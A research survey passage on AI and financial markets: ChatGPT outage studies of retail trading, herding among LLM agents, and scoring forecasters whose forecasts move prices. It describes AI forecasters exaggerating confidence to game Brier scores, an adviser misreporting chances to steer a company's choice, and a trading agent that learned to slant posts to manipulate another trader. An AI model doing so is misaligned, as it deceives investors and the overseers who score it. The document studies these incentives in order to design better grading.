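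where s is the current price, r is the value implied by the model that most dealers use, and ε is the strength of the pull towards that value. If s is 100, r stays at 104 and ε is 0.5 a day, the expected price after one day is about 101.6. If ε is zero, the dealers' model has no effect.

Kleitsikas and colleagues looked for a fixed point, a strategy that is still the best response to prices after its use has changed them. They first considered dealers who care only about expected profit and may expect the price to rise or fall. Among the strategies they considered, the only stable one is to value the asset at its current price. Then r equals s, and the pull disappears. A shared belief that the price will rise can push it up for a while, but the belief does not last, because a dealer who understands the feedback can profit by trading against the others.

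They then considered dealers who dislike risk. A dealer who has bought a lot of the asset lowers both quotes to attract buyers. When many dealers do this together, the price falls. A stable strategy exists here too, but it requires larger adjustments than the textbook strategy, which ignores the feedback. If ε multiplied by the time left in the trading session equals 1, a dealer who would lower the quotes by 1.00 under the textbook strategy should lower them by 1.72.

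The proofs show that these fixed points exist, given the equation, but not that dealers would reach them. Dealers who keep adjusting to the latest prices may never settle, like forecasters who keep correcting their last error. The paper leaves open what happens when several dealers understand the feedback and compete. The result for risk-averse dealers also depends on simplifying assumptions, for example that a dealer expects to buy as often as to sell.

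In simulations with 1,000 runs for each setting, dealers who allowed for the feedback earned more than those who followed the textbook strategy once ε exceeded about 4. The textbook strategy did worse as ε grew because it relies on prices moving at random, and its own popularity made them partly predictable. This is a small-scale example of counterperformativity. But the simulated prices came from the same equation as the theory, so the results cannot show that real markets behave this way.

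Kleitsikas and colleagues assume a pull towards the dealers' model, but whether that pull existed in Chicago is the point in dispute. They used no market data and left option pricing for future work. Applying their equation to the Chicago exchange would require estimating ε from 1970s option prices. Even a high estimate would not settle the argument with MacKenzie's critics, because cheaper trading would also have made prices return faster to the formula's values.

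## AI chatbots as investment advisers: evidence from ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, sometimes stops working for an hour or two while the stock market is open. These outages let economists compare trading with and without it, which they could never do with the Black-Scholes formula. Like Black's printed price sheets, a chatbot can give many traders similar answers at the same time, and regulators worry that this could make them buy or sell together.

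### How many investors ask a chatbot, and what they ask

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely, depending on who was surveyed and what they were asked. The FINRA Foundation's *What Matters to Consumers When Assessing Information for Financial Decision-Making* (2025) found that only 4% of consumers used AI chatbots for information about managing money, while 45% used websites. According to Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones found that about three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and that 18% of these had asked an AI tool. That works out to 13 or 14% of all adults.

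People who already trade use AI more. The trading platform eToro surveyed 11,000 private investors in 13 countries, and 19% said they used AI tools to choose or change their investments, up from 13% a year earlier (eToro, *Retail investors flock to AI tools*, 2025). Among 1,000 American investors, the share was 30% (eToro, *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools*, 2025). These figures are probably on the high side, because "AI tools" can include more than chatbots and eToro has a commercial interest in the subject.

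*Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes a study by Frank Ecker, Xitong Li, Yilan Li and Fan Wu of more than 1.7 million stock-related queries on one of China's largest AI platforms. In 77.6% of the queries, users wanted the chatbot to connect or interpret facts, for example to explain why something had happened to a company or to compare it with a rival. Users wanted it to find information in 44.5% of queries and to summarize in only 3.3%. Many users began with broad questions, such as which shares were worth watching, and became more specific over time.

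Queries rose around major company announcements, roughly in line with media coverage. Many investors apparently hear the news elsewhere and then ask a chatbot what it means. The chatbot's influence is hard to measure because the news is moving the price at the same time.

### What an outage can reveal

Outages help researchers test whether ChatGPT affects trading because they remove the chatbot without changing the news. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 outages and identifies the causes of 11, which included software bugs, unstable databases and a power failure at a data centre. None of these causes had any plausible connection with share prices, so if trading changes whenever ChatGPT fails, the loss of the chatbot is a likely cause.

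Economists who study ChatGPT outages see only trades, so they do not know what investors would have asked ChatGPT, what it would have answered, or which accounts belong to its users. Someone who would have traded if ChatGPT had been working might have wanted a price forecast from it, or help reading a balance sheet.

Investors can also switch to another chatbot when ChatGPT is down, so studying ChatGPT outages alone would understate the effect of chatbots in general. Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic therefore included outages at Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as LeCompte (2026) describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. They also separated outages at one provider from outages at several, which leave investors with fewer alternatives. Using data from March 2023 to November 2025, they compared how shares react to news with and without an outage.

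### Trading during 21 outages

The outages in He's study took place during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted from 16 minutes to the whole trading day. He divided each outage into five-minute intervals and compared them with the same times of day, for the same shares, on the five previous trading days. On 20 March 2023, for instance, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. New York time and was still down when the market closed at 4 p.m. He compared that afternoon with 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, leaving out the 15th because ChatGPT had also failed that day. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 shares.

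To identify trades by retail investors (private individuals), He used the fact that dealers often give them a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. The table shows how trading changed during outages. The t-statistic is the estimated change divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Change during outages | t-statistic |
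|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | −2.30 |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% | −2.40 |
| Price movement after a typical trade | −15% | −2.03 |
| Gap between dealers' buying and selling prices | −2.5% | −2.50 |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9.0% | −2.18 |
| Company-specific volatility | −12.1% | −4.02 |
| Industry-wide volatility | −20.6% | −4.79 |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% | −2.92 |

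Retail volume still fell when He excluded days with company news, outages near major economic announcements, and outages shorter than half an hour. As a further check, He repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, and found volume about 2.4% lower than normal and the number of trades 3.6% lower. Neither figure is statistically significant, but both are roughly half as large as the real effects, so a quiet spell in the market may explain part of the decline.

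The fall in market-wide volatility is the most striking result and one of the least secure. All shares experience the same market movements, so thousands of shares provide little more evidence about market-wide volatility than one index would, and there were only 21 outages. The comparison days for the long outage of 20 March 2023 fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when markets were unusually turbulent. When He repeated the analysis with false dates, company-specific and industry-wide volatility did not change significantly, but He did not report the result for market-wide volatility. It is also hard to see how a 5.6% drop in retail trading could remove more than a quarter of the market's volatility.

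### Did ChatGPT make investors trade alike?

He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer", partly because three measures of disagreement among investors rose during outages. These measures use unusually heavy trading in a share as a sign of disagreement and do not record investors' opinions.

A more direct test compares how lopsided retail orders were when ChatGPT was working and when it was down. If the chatbot told everyone to sell, sellers should have outnumbered buyers by more than usual while it was working. There was no significant difference. The balance between buying and selling was steadier with ChatGPT available, but only by about 1%.

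He also found that shares moved together more when ChatGPT was working. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 20.8% of the variation in five-minute returns on comparison days and 14.1% during outages. Each outage supplies one day of prices, while its comparison group supplies up to five, and chance alone makes shares seem to move together more in a shorter sample. He subtracts an allowance for chance, but this can also remove some of the real common movement, which could account for part of the gap.

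Suppose a common pattern explains 30% of the variation both with and without ChatGPT, and chance accounts for 10% of the rest in the long sample and 30% in the short one. The measured figures are then 37% and 51%. Subtracting 10% and 30% leaves 27% and 21%, a drop of 6 points during outages even though the true figure has not changed. A different test of whether stocks moved together also suggested herding, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

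### Selling that overshoots

Investors do no harm by trading alike if they are right. He therefore checked whether prices reversed after retail investors mostly bought or mostly sold, which would suggest an overreaction. The table shows the returns He's estimates imply after five minutes in which every retail order was on the same side, compared with five minutes of balanced orders.

| Retail orders | Next five minutes | Next three days |
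|---|---|---|
| All selling, ChatGPT working | −0.009% | +0.20% |
| All selling, outage | +0.004% | −0.29% |
| All buying, ChatGPT working | +0.007% | +0.16% |
| All buying, outage | +0.014% | −0.39% |

When ChatGPT was working, prices fell a little further after heavy selling and then recovered, so the sellers would have done better to wait. When heavy selling happened during an outage, prices were lower three days later, so the sellers had been right to sell. The study concludes that ChatGPT leads retail investors to overreact together when they sell.

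The evidence for this is weak. The difference between selling with and without ChatGPT is significant only at the 10% level over three days, and is not significant even at that level over five. The recovery of 0.20% is also about 20 times the initial fall, although the estimates leave out the five minutes of selling, when prices may have fallen further. When He repeated the test with false dates, the apparent five-day effect was larger than with the real dates.

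Two further tests support He's interpretation. The three-day difference became significant at the 1% level after He removed the part of selling that recent orders and price changes could predict. The effect was also weaker for companies with more recent news, which He had expected because ChatGPT should give its users more varied answers when it has more information to draw on.

Retail purchases, by contrast, did well over three days when ChatGPT was working and badly during outages, a difference significant at the 1% level. He says that outages had no significant effect on buying, and he concentrates on selling because, he argues, people buy whatever catches their attention but think harder about selling shares they already own. However, the three-day estimate suggests that ChatGPT may have improved investors' purchases while making their sales worse.

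### Informed traders or a herd?

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also studied ChatGPT outages, eight of them between February and August 2023, but drew a more favourable conclusion. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume fell by about 10%, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, gives a figure of about 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' own university.

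The decline began about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed. The delay suggests that investors were using it for research rather than to place orders, because orders would have stopped at once. The decline was larger for companies that had just released news and for those owned largely by institutions that trade often.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao's 2024 draft found, as He's study did, that individual trades moved prices less during outages and that volatility fell. It also found a smaller gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. Cheng and colleagues took these changes as signs that fewer well-informed people were trading, whereas He took them as signs that investors had stopped trading as a herd.

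Either explanation is possible because dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices for two reasons. A customer may know something the dealer does not, or many customers may sell at once and leave the dealer with unwanted shares. An outage that reduced either risk would narrow the gap. Later prices are a better guide, and Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. The estimates by He of what happened after retail selling are too imprecise to outweigh that result.

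Both groups could be right about different investors. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, studied outages at stockbrokers. When Robinhood, an app popular with beginners, went down, the shares that retail investors favoured became easier to trade and less volatile. When traditional retail brokers went down, the opposite happened. ChatGPT may similarly help a fund manager read an earnings report while leading beginners to make the same trade. He identified retail orders separately, but the figures for volatility and dealers' prices reflect all trading, including by institutions.

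The length of an interruption may also matter. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that dealers' prices moved further apart during the ban and analysts' forecasts became less accurate. In the short outages, dealers' prices had moved closer together. Investors can still use research from that morning during a two-hour outage, but over a month they lose much of what the chatbot would have contributed.

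### When too many people use the same adviser

Qiang Cheng, who co-wrote the 2025 study, told Lee that the gains came from relatively few users. If nearly everyone relied on one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and its mistakes would move prices. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* (Wang, 2026) models this problem. In the model, chatbots help investors understand news but also lead them to make the same errors, so as adoption grows, markets become more efficient at first and then less efficient.

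A simplified example shows why. Suppose good news makes a share worth 4 more. Traders without a chatbot miss the news, while chatbot users understand it but all make the same error, typically 2.5 too high or too low. If the price is the average of all traders' estimates, its typical error depends on how many of them use the chatbot.

| Traders using the chatbot | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|
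| None | 4.0 |
| 25% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 2.1 |
| All | 2.5 |

The price is most accurate when about 72% of traders use the chatbot. Beyond that, additional users make the price less accurate because the chatbot's shared error distorts it more than their better understanding of the news improves it. Even when everyone uses the chatbot, the price is more accurate than when no one does.

Wang used ChatGPT outages to estimate which companies' shares were most exposed to the chatbot. Price efficiency increased more for these shares after ChatGPT's launch, and the effect peaked about 10.5 months later, around October 2023. Prices also adjusted more slowly during outages, which supports Cheng and colleagues' findings.

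Cheng and colleagues found benefits and He found harm. A shift from benefit to harm over time can explain only part of this disagreement, because 14 of He's 21 outages came before the middle of October 2023. Comparing those outages with the later ones would test for such a shift, although seven later outages would give imprecise results.

Competing chatbots may also disagree. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave models from six providers the same news headlines from 2023 and 2024 and asked how each headline would affect the company's share price. For a headline about the cinema chain AMC selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted a positive effect on AMC's shares the next day and two predicted a negative one. Shares on which the models disagreed more had heavier trading and slightly lower returns over the rest of the week.

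Disagreement among investors may push a share's price too high before it later falls, because optimists can always buy the share, while pessimists who do not own it have to sell it short. The link between the models' disagreement and returns was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were acting on chatbots' advice. ChatGPT could therefore make its users' views more alike while making them disagree more with users of other chatbots.

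### Herding among AI agents in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can see what a model was told and how it responded, which they can't see in outage studies. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an imaginary asset. Each participant received a private clue about the asset's value and could see how others had traded. Participants herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the trend.

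Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models. The models followed their private clues in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded their clue because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the trend. The models became more willing to learn from earlier trades when Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, but they still rarely followed the crowd.

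The models did well when green stood for a high value and red for a low one, but made very few rational choices when the colours were reversed.

Hansen and Lee's results do not contradict He's findings, because their experiment gave each model different private information and tested whether it imitated others. Two ChatGPT users can make the same trade without knowing about each other, because they received the same answer. Hansen and Lee say their experiment does not address this risk.

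Models are more likely to agree with an opinion when it is included in the text they read. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave 18 models 8,868 analyst reports and asked them to rate each company as bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report stated the analyst's rating in its first sentence. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when that sentence was removed and 94.6% of the time when it was included. Models also tended to follow false ratings that contradicted the rest of the report.

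Even without the first sentence of each report, the models could easily agree with the analysts, because 72% of the ratings were bullish and the rest of each report argued for its rating. Copying the analysts did not help the models predict returns. With the ratings visible, they were right about 33% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. A chatbot that copies analysts can still spread their influence by passing their opinions on to investors who never read the reports.

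### Similar models in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when similar models trade together. They first gave seven models 64 scenarios and measured how far each model's trades departed from what the gap between price and value would justify. More capable models had more similar departures. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so using several providers may offer less protection than it seems.

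A formula in the paper shows why similar errors matter. If N traders each make errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, then

average squared error of the group = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. If 100 traders each misjudge a share by about 10, and their errors are unrelated, their average is wrong by about 1. If a chatbot halves each trader's error to 5 but raises the correlation between errors to 0.25, the average is wrong by about 2.5, so the group forecasts worse even though each trader forecasts better.

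Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents that saw an imprecise estimate of the value, and the rest were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

In another version, every agent also read eight comments claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30% too high. The more AI agents there were, the less accurate the price became. With only AI agents trading, the price's average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The agents had always traded in the right direction when the comments were mixed. With these comments, the three models did so 54%, 68% and 42% of the time.

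The comments in the simulation told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the agents' mistakes may have come more from following instructions than from poor judgement. The market also had no informed people who could profit by buying when the price was too low. Real markets have such buyers, so a widely read bearish essay such as the Citrini report would meet more resistance there. The simulation still supports Wang's argument, because similarity between traders helped when their information was accurate and did damage when it was false.

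### From shared advice to a single forecast

The outage studies are good evidence that some investors trade differently when they can use ChatGPT. They do not show that ChatGPT moved a particular share's price by predicting it. The experiments recorded the models' answers in settings where those answers could not affect a real share price.

The Chinese query data come closest to showing that a chatbot's answers move share prices. Li reports that shares tended to have positive abnormal returns on days when the chatbot's answers about them were favourable, especially when users reacted well to the answers. Li does not claim that the answers caused the returns. Good news in the morning could both lift the price and make the chatbot's afternoon answers more favourable, just as an analyst may upgrade a share after it has risen.

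An ordinary event study of chatbot forecasts would be difficult because they usually have no announcement date. Jim Cramer's viewers all heard a recommendation on the same evening and knew that others had heard it too. Chatbot users ask at different times, word their questions differently and do not see one another's answers, so they have less reason to rush to trade before everyone else. Any effect on the price may be spread over days.

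Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed research on AI agents that trade and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. For chatbots that only advise, a researcher would need records of the time and content of each answer and of the user's later trades.

Even those records would not separate the chatbot's influence from that of the news it used. A chatbot company could separate them by randomly choosing some shares each day for which the chatbot would give facts but no price forecast, then comparing their prices with those of the other shares. The news would be similar in both groups on average, so a consistent price difference in the direction of the forecasts would show that the forecasts had moved prices.

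## Scoring an AI forecaster on skill when its forecasts move prices

A company that publishes AI price forecasts can score them by comparing each one with the price at the end of a set window, such as a day or a month. If investors act on the forecasts, the scores measure influence as well as skill. A chatbot's scores could improve because its analysis of companies got better, or only because more people began to follow its forecasts.

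### What a short window measures

Suppose three AI forecasters each recommend a different share that trades at 100, and their readers push each price to 104 within an hour. The first forecaster has found news that makes its share worth 104. The second has found news that makes its share worth 102, and the rest of the rise is price pressure. The third has found nothing. If no other news arrives, the prices a month later will be about 104, 102 and 100, so they can be used to tell the forecasters apart.

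| Reason for the rise | Price after a month | Gain after a day | Gain after a month | Gain after a month, measured from 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 104 | +4% | +4% | 0% |
| Half information, half price pressure | 102 | +4% | +2% | −1.9% |
| Price pressure | 100 | +4% | 0% | −3.8% |

A one-day window gives all three the same score. The shares that Jim Cramer recommended jumped overnight and took months to fall back, so even a one-week window would have counted most of each jump as skill.

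An AI forecaster scored over a short window can gain from moving prices without planning beyond that window. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. If confident recommendations attract more buyers, they score better within the window, and the system learns to make more of them. Unlike a tipster, who has to decide when to sell to profit from a recommendation's effect on the price, the forecaster is rewarded automatically when the window closes. Training it to ignore everything after that point therefore does not remove the incentive to attract buyers.

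### Why certainty can score better than honesty

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a share will end the week above 100. The most common way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. That 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the share ends above 100 and 0.49 if it doesn't.

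The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero for an accurate forecast. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. Forecasters usually can't control the second term, but a forecaster whose forecasts move prices can.

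Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of the event 0.4 + 0.4p, because a more confident forecast attracts more buyers.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

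The only fixed point is two-thirds, but a forecast of 100% has the best expected score, even though the event then happens only 80% of the time. Lower scores are better. Compared with forecasting two-thirds, overstating the chance by 20 percentage points adds 0.040 to the score, but the extra buying makes the event more predictable, which subtracts 0.062.

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its influence is included. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes the original forecast produces. In the share example, 100% is optimal and two-thirds is stable.

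The way a developer trains the forecaster helps determine whether its forecast ends up at 100% or two-thirds. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of different published forecasts, so it pushes the forecaster towards 100%. A developer could instead retrain the forecaster on past outcomes as if its forecasts had not influenced them. Each observed frequency then becomes the next forecast, which moves from 50% to 60%, then 64%, and so on towards two-thirds. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points or close to them. But if the developer trains a dozen models this way and keeps the one with the best live scores, this selection again favours models whose influence on the outcome improves their scores.

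A developer could detect the 100% forecasts by checking whether events that the system calls certain always happen. That check doesn't help when more than one forecast would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for the chance of a run after each forecast, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the 90% forecast makes a run nine times as likely. Announcing that a run is certain gets the best expected score, 0.054, because the formula then gives a 94.6% chance of a run.

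### How general the problem is

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes-or-no events and two kinds of influence. In the first, the chance of the event moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the share example. In the second, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The paper considers strictly proper scoring rules, under which only the honest forecast earns the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. With either kind of influence, every such rule gives forecasters a reason to depart from the original chance of the event, unless that chance is 0, 50 or 100%. The first kind leads them to exaggerate and the second to understate.

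Fines reduce the exaggeration but do not eliminate it. Chan assumed that an auditor is more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the truth. In the share example, an expected fine of half the squared distance from two-thirds lowers the forecaster's best forecast from 100% to 76%, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 68%. The forecaster always gains from a slight exaggeration, because the fine for it is tiny compared with the gain from influence. Paying the forecaster a flat fee, minus any fines, would make an honest forecast its best choice. But the auditor would need some idea of what an honest forecast looks like, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

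Oesterheld and colleagues allow the outcome to respond to the forecast in any way. They assume that the forecaster knows the response but whoever sets the scoring rule does not. For every strictly proper rule, they found responses that have a single fixed point but let some other forecast score better. If the responses vary smoothly and at random, an honest forecast almost never scores best, unless it gives some outcome a chance of zero. They also calculated that, with the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the share example, that limit is 0.4 × 50 = 20 percentage points, which is the gap that the 100% forecast produces.

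For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired, if its designer knows how strong the response to the forecast can be. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With an exponential rule like the one Oesterheld and colleagues use, the best-scoring forecast in the share example could be 70% when the true chance is 68%. A small mistake would then lower the forecaster's score about 28 times as much near 67% as near 50%, so an AI system trained on the rule might forecast badly around 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that brings the best-scoring forecast this close to an honest one has a similar drawback.

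With three or more possible outcomes, such as a price that rises, falls or stays the same, no proper scoring rule can reduce the forecast error below a minimum that depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, scored with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were typically as far from the truth as a forecast that puts one outcome's probability 7 percentage points too high and another's 7 points too low.

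Boeken and colleagues studied conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each of several conditions. They proved that a scoring rule cannot guarantee that honest forecasts score best if it can give a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event a better score than a perfect forecast of a hard one, as the Brier score can. This impossibility theorem assumes that a forecast can affect which condition arises but has no further effect on the outcome.

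An example they adapt from earlier work shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a company asks an AI adviser about two projects and will choose the one more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the adviser is honest, the company picks the first project and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser gives the first project a 20% chance and the second its true 25%, the company picks the second and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for the first project was wrong, because the company never carries it out.

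### A trading agent that learned to slant its posts

These proofs show which forecasts would score best, but training might not produce them. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested whether a trading agent would learn to use its influence. The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and an index fund from five days. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. About every 30 seconds it produced two numbers, without being told what either meant. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the tone of a social media post that a language model then wrote about the stock. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall tone.

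Without the posts, the agent made an average of about $533 per one-hour session. With them it made about $803, 50% more, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The second trader's results worsened by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to choose a tone that pushed the second trader into trades that helped the agent. One post accused other traders of a "pump and dump", in which someone talks up a share in order to sell it.

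The $270 gain is uncertain because profits varied widely between sessions. It is only about 1.4 times its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the sessions as independent. Both versions of the experiment used the same shares and days, so a session-by-session comparison might be more precise. The results also come from the same hour of trading that Byrd used to train the agent. When Byrd tested the agent on a later half hour, without the second trader, its average profit was $20, so its trading skill mostly did not carry over to new data.

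The second trader was also unrealistically easy to fool, because it followed the tone of the posts and never learned from its losses. A trader who learned might start to ignore the posts. But the posts came from small language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might write more persuasive ones.

Byrd rewarded the agent for profit, not accuracy, so the agent resembles a tipster more than a scored forecaster. Its training also gave later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. The experiment shows that a system can learn to use its influence without being told to, but it does not test a forecaster rewarded only for its score in one window.

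### Starting later or waiting longer

The simplest remedy is to measure the gain from the price just after publication. In the first table, the second forecaster's share rises from 100 to 104 on publication and ends at 102, so a 2% gain becomes a 1.9% loss. The forecaster no longer gets credit for the initial jump, and any reversal counts against it.

This method also discards information about skill and penalises forecasters for having readers. The first forecaster was right about its share but scores zero, because readers acted on the news at once. If nobody had read the forecast, the price would have stayed at 100 until the news came out some other way, and the same forecaster would have scored 4%. The right starting time is also unclear. Prices adjusted within a minute to positive reports on CNBC, but drifted for months after some analysts' recommendations. If a forecast keeps attracting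 buyers after the starting time, its influence still raises the score.

With a longer window, the forecaster still gets credit for real information and price pressure has time to fade, but the results are noisier. Suppose a share's price normally varies by 1% a day and the true average gain from a forecaster's recommendations is 1%. To show that the average gain is two standard errors above zero, the grader needs about 4 independent recommendations with a one-day window, 80 with a one-month window and 1,000 with a one-year window. The developer may have replaced the system by the time the results arrive.

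Even a long scoring window can't separate skill from influence if the forecast changes what the asset is worth. A government that defaults because a forecast frightened its lenders will still be in default a year later.

### Forecasts that nobody sees

A grader can avoid the influence by keeping some forecasts secret. The AI system produces all its forecasts in the usual way, and a random draw decides which ones to withhold until the window closes. Only the withheld forecasts are scored. Because a secret forecast cannot affect its outcome, an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on the problem took a similar approach, for example by asking an AI system to predict worlds it cannot influence.

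The forecaster must not know in advance which forecasts the grader will withhold, or it could be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest. It therefore has to give one answer for both cases. In the share example, suppose the event has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The best forecast is then 60%, but publishing it raises the chance to 64%. Readers get an accurate forecast of what would have happened without publication, but it is now 4 percentage points too low. That error is small, but it could be large for a bank whose depositors are ready to run.

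Withholding also reduces the sample. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a grader needs about 350 forecasts to reliably detect an average Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and about four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01. If the grader withholds a tenth of the forecasts, detecting the 0.02 advantage requires about 3,500 forecasts in total. Customers also have to accept not seeing some of the forecasts they are paying for.

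Keeping a forecast secret protects the score only if the same forecast does not reach the market some other way. A chatbot might give a user almost the same forecast that the grader is withholding, and a rival chatbot might publish a nearly identical one.

### Conditional forecasts and estimated errors

Conditional forecasts account for influence by predicting the price separately under each response the forecast might cause. In the earlier price-support example, no single forecast could be right, but a forecast of 110 with support and 90 without it can be. The conditions have to cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. That is feasible when one authority makes one decision, but a forecast about a popular share acts through thousands of traders. Boeken and colleagues accept that their assumption of full coverage may be hard to justify in practice. The grader also never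 learns what would have happened under the conditions that did not arise.

The two-project example shows that ordinary scoring of conditional forecasts does not guarantee honesty. One solution is to pay the adviser a bonus if the chosen project succeeds, which removes any reason to steer the company towards the worse one. The adviser could still report chances of 20% and 10% instead of 50% and 25%, because the company would make the same choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small payment for accuracy corrects the forecast for the chosen project, if the grader knows the minimum difference in value between the options. This method is hard to apply to a stock market, where no single person chooses the outcome.

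Their other solution is to score only the forecaster's error, which is the first term of the expected Brier score. Statisticians call this term the divergence between the forecast and the true chance. The forecaster then gains nothing by making an event more predictable. In the share example, the expected penalty is zero for the honest forecast and 0.040 for the forecast of 100%.

The grader has to estimate the true chance from repeated outcomes. If an event happens in a fraction m of n cases, an estimate of the forecaster's error that is right on average is

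(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second part corrects for luck. If a forecaster gives a 100% chance in ten cases and the event happens in eight, the estimate is 0.040 − 0.018 = 0.022. A single estimate can be too high, too low or even negative, but honest forecasts do best on average.

The formula requires at least two outcomes for every condition, but a share has only one price at the end of a given week, so the grader would have to pool similar forecasts for different shares. With pooling, a forecaster that knows nothing about individual shares can give each one the average chance and have no measurable error. Subtracting the unpredictability therefore removes the reward for telling one share from another as well as the reward for influence. This makes the score better as a test of honesty than as a measure of skill.

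Comparing the forecaster with a rival also cancels out the event's unpredictability, since both forecast the same event. Boeken and colleagues mention a proposal by Rubi Hudson (2025) for forecasters to compete for a fixed total reward. But if the rival is a market price recorded before publication, the forecaster can gain by pushing the outcome away from that price. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance in the share example, which gives a Brier score of 0.250 whatever happens. The honest forecast is expected to beat that score by 0.028, and a forecast of 100% by 0.050.

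### What current benchmarks correct for

Benchmarks for AI forecasters mostly guard against the possibility that a model already knows the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 benchmarks and lists how each one controls the information available to the forecaster. None of these controls corrects for a forecast's effect on its own outcome. The survey names this effect as a risk in markets but says existing evaluations have not yet established that it occurs.

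Forecasts cannot influence the outcomes in benchmarks that use past events, but models may have seen those outcomes in training. Live benchmarks avoid this problem by using future events, whose outcomes the forecasts could influence. That influence is probably negligible in most live benchmarks for now, since few people trade on a test system's forecasts and many of the questions are about politics or sport. It would matter more if a company used the same method to score a popular chatbot's share price forecasts.

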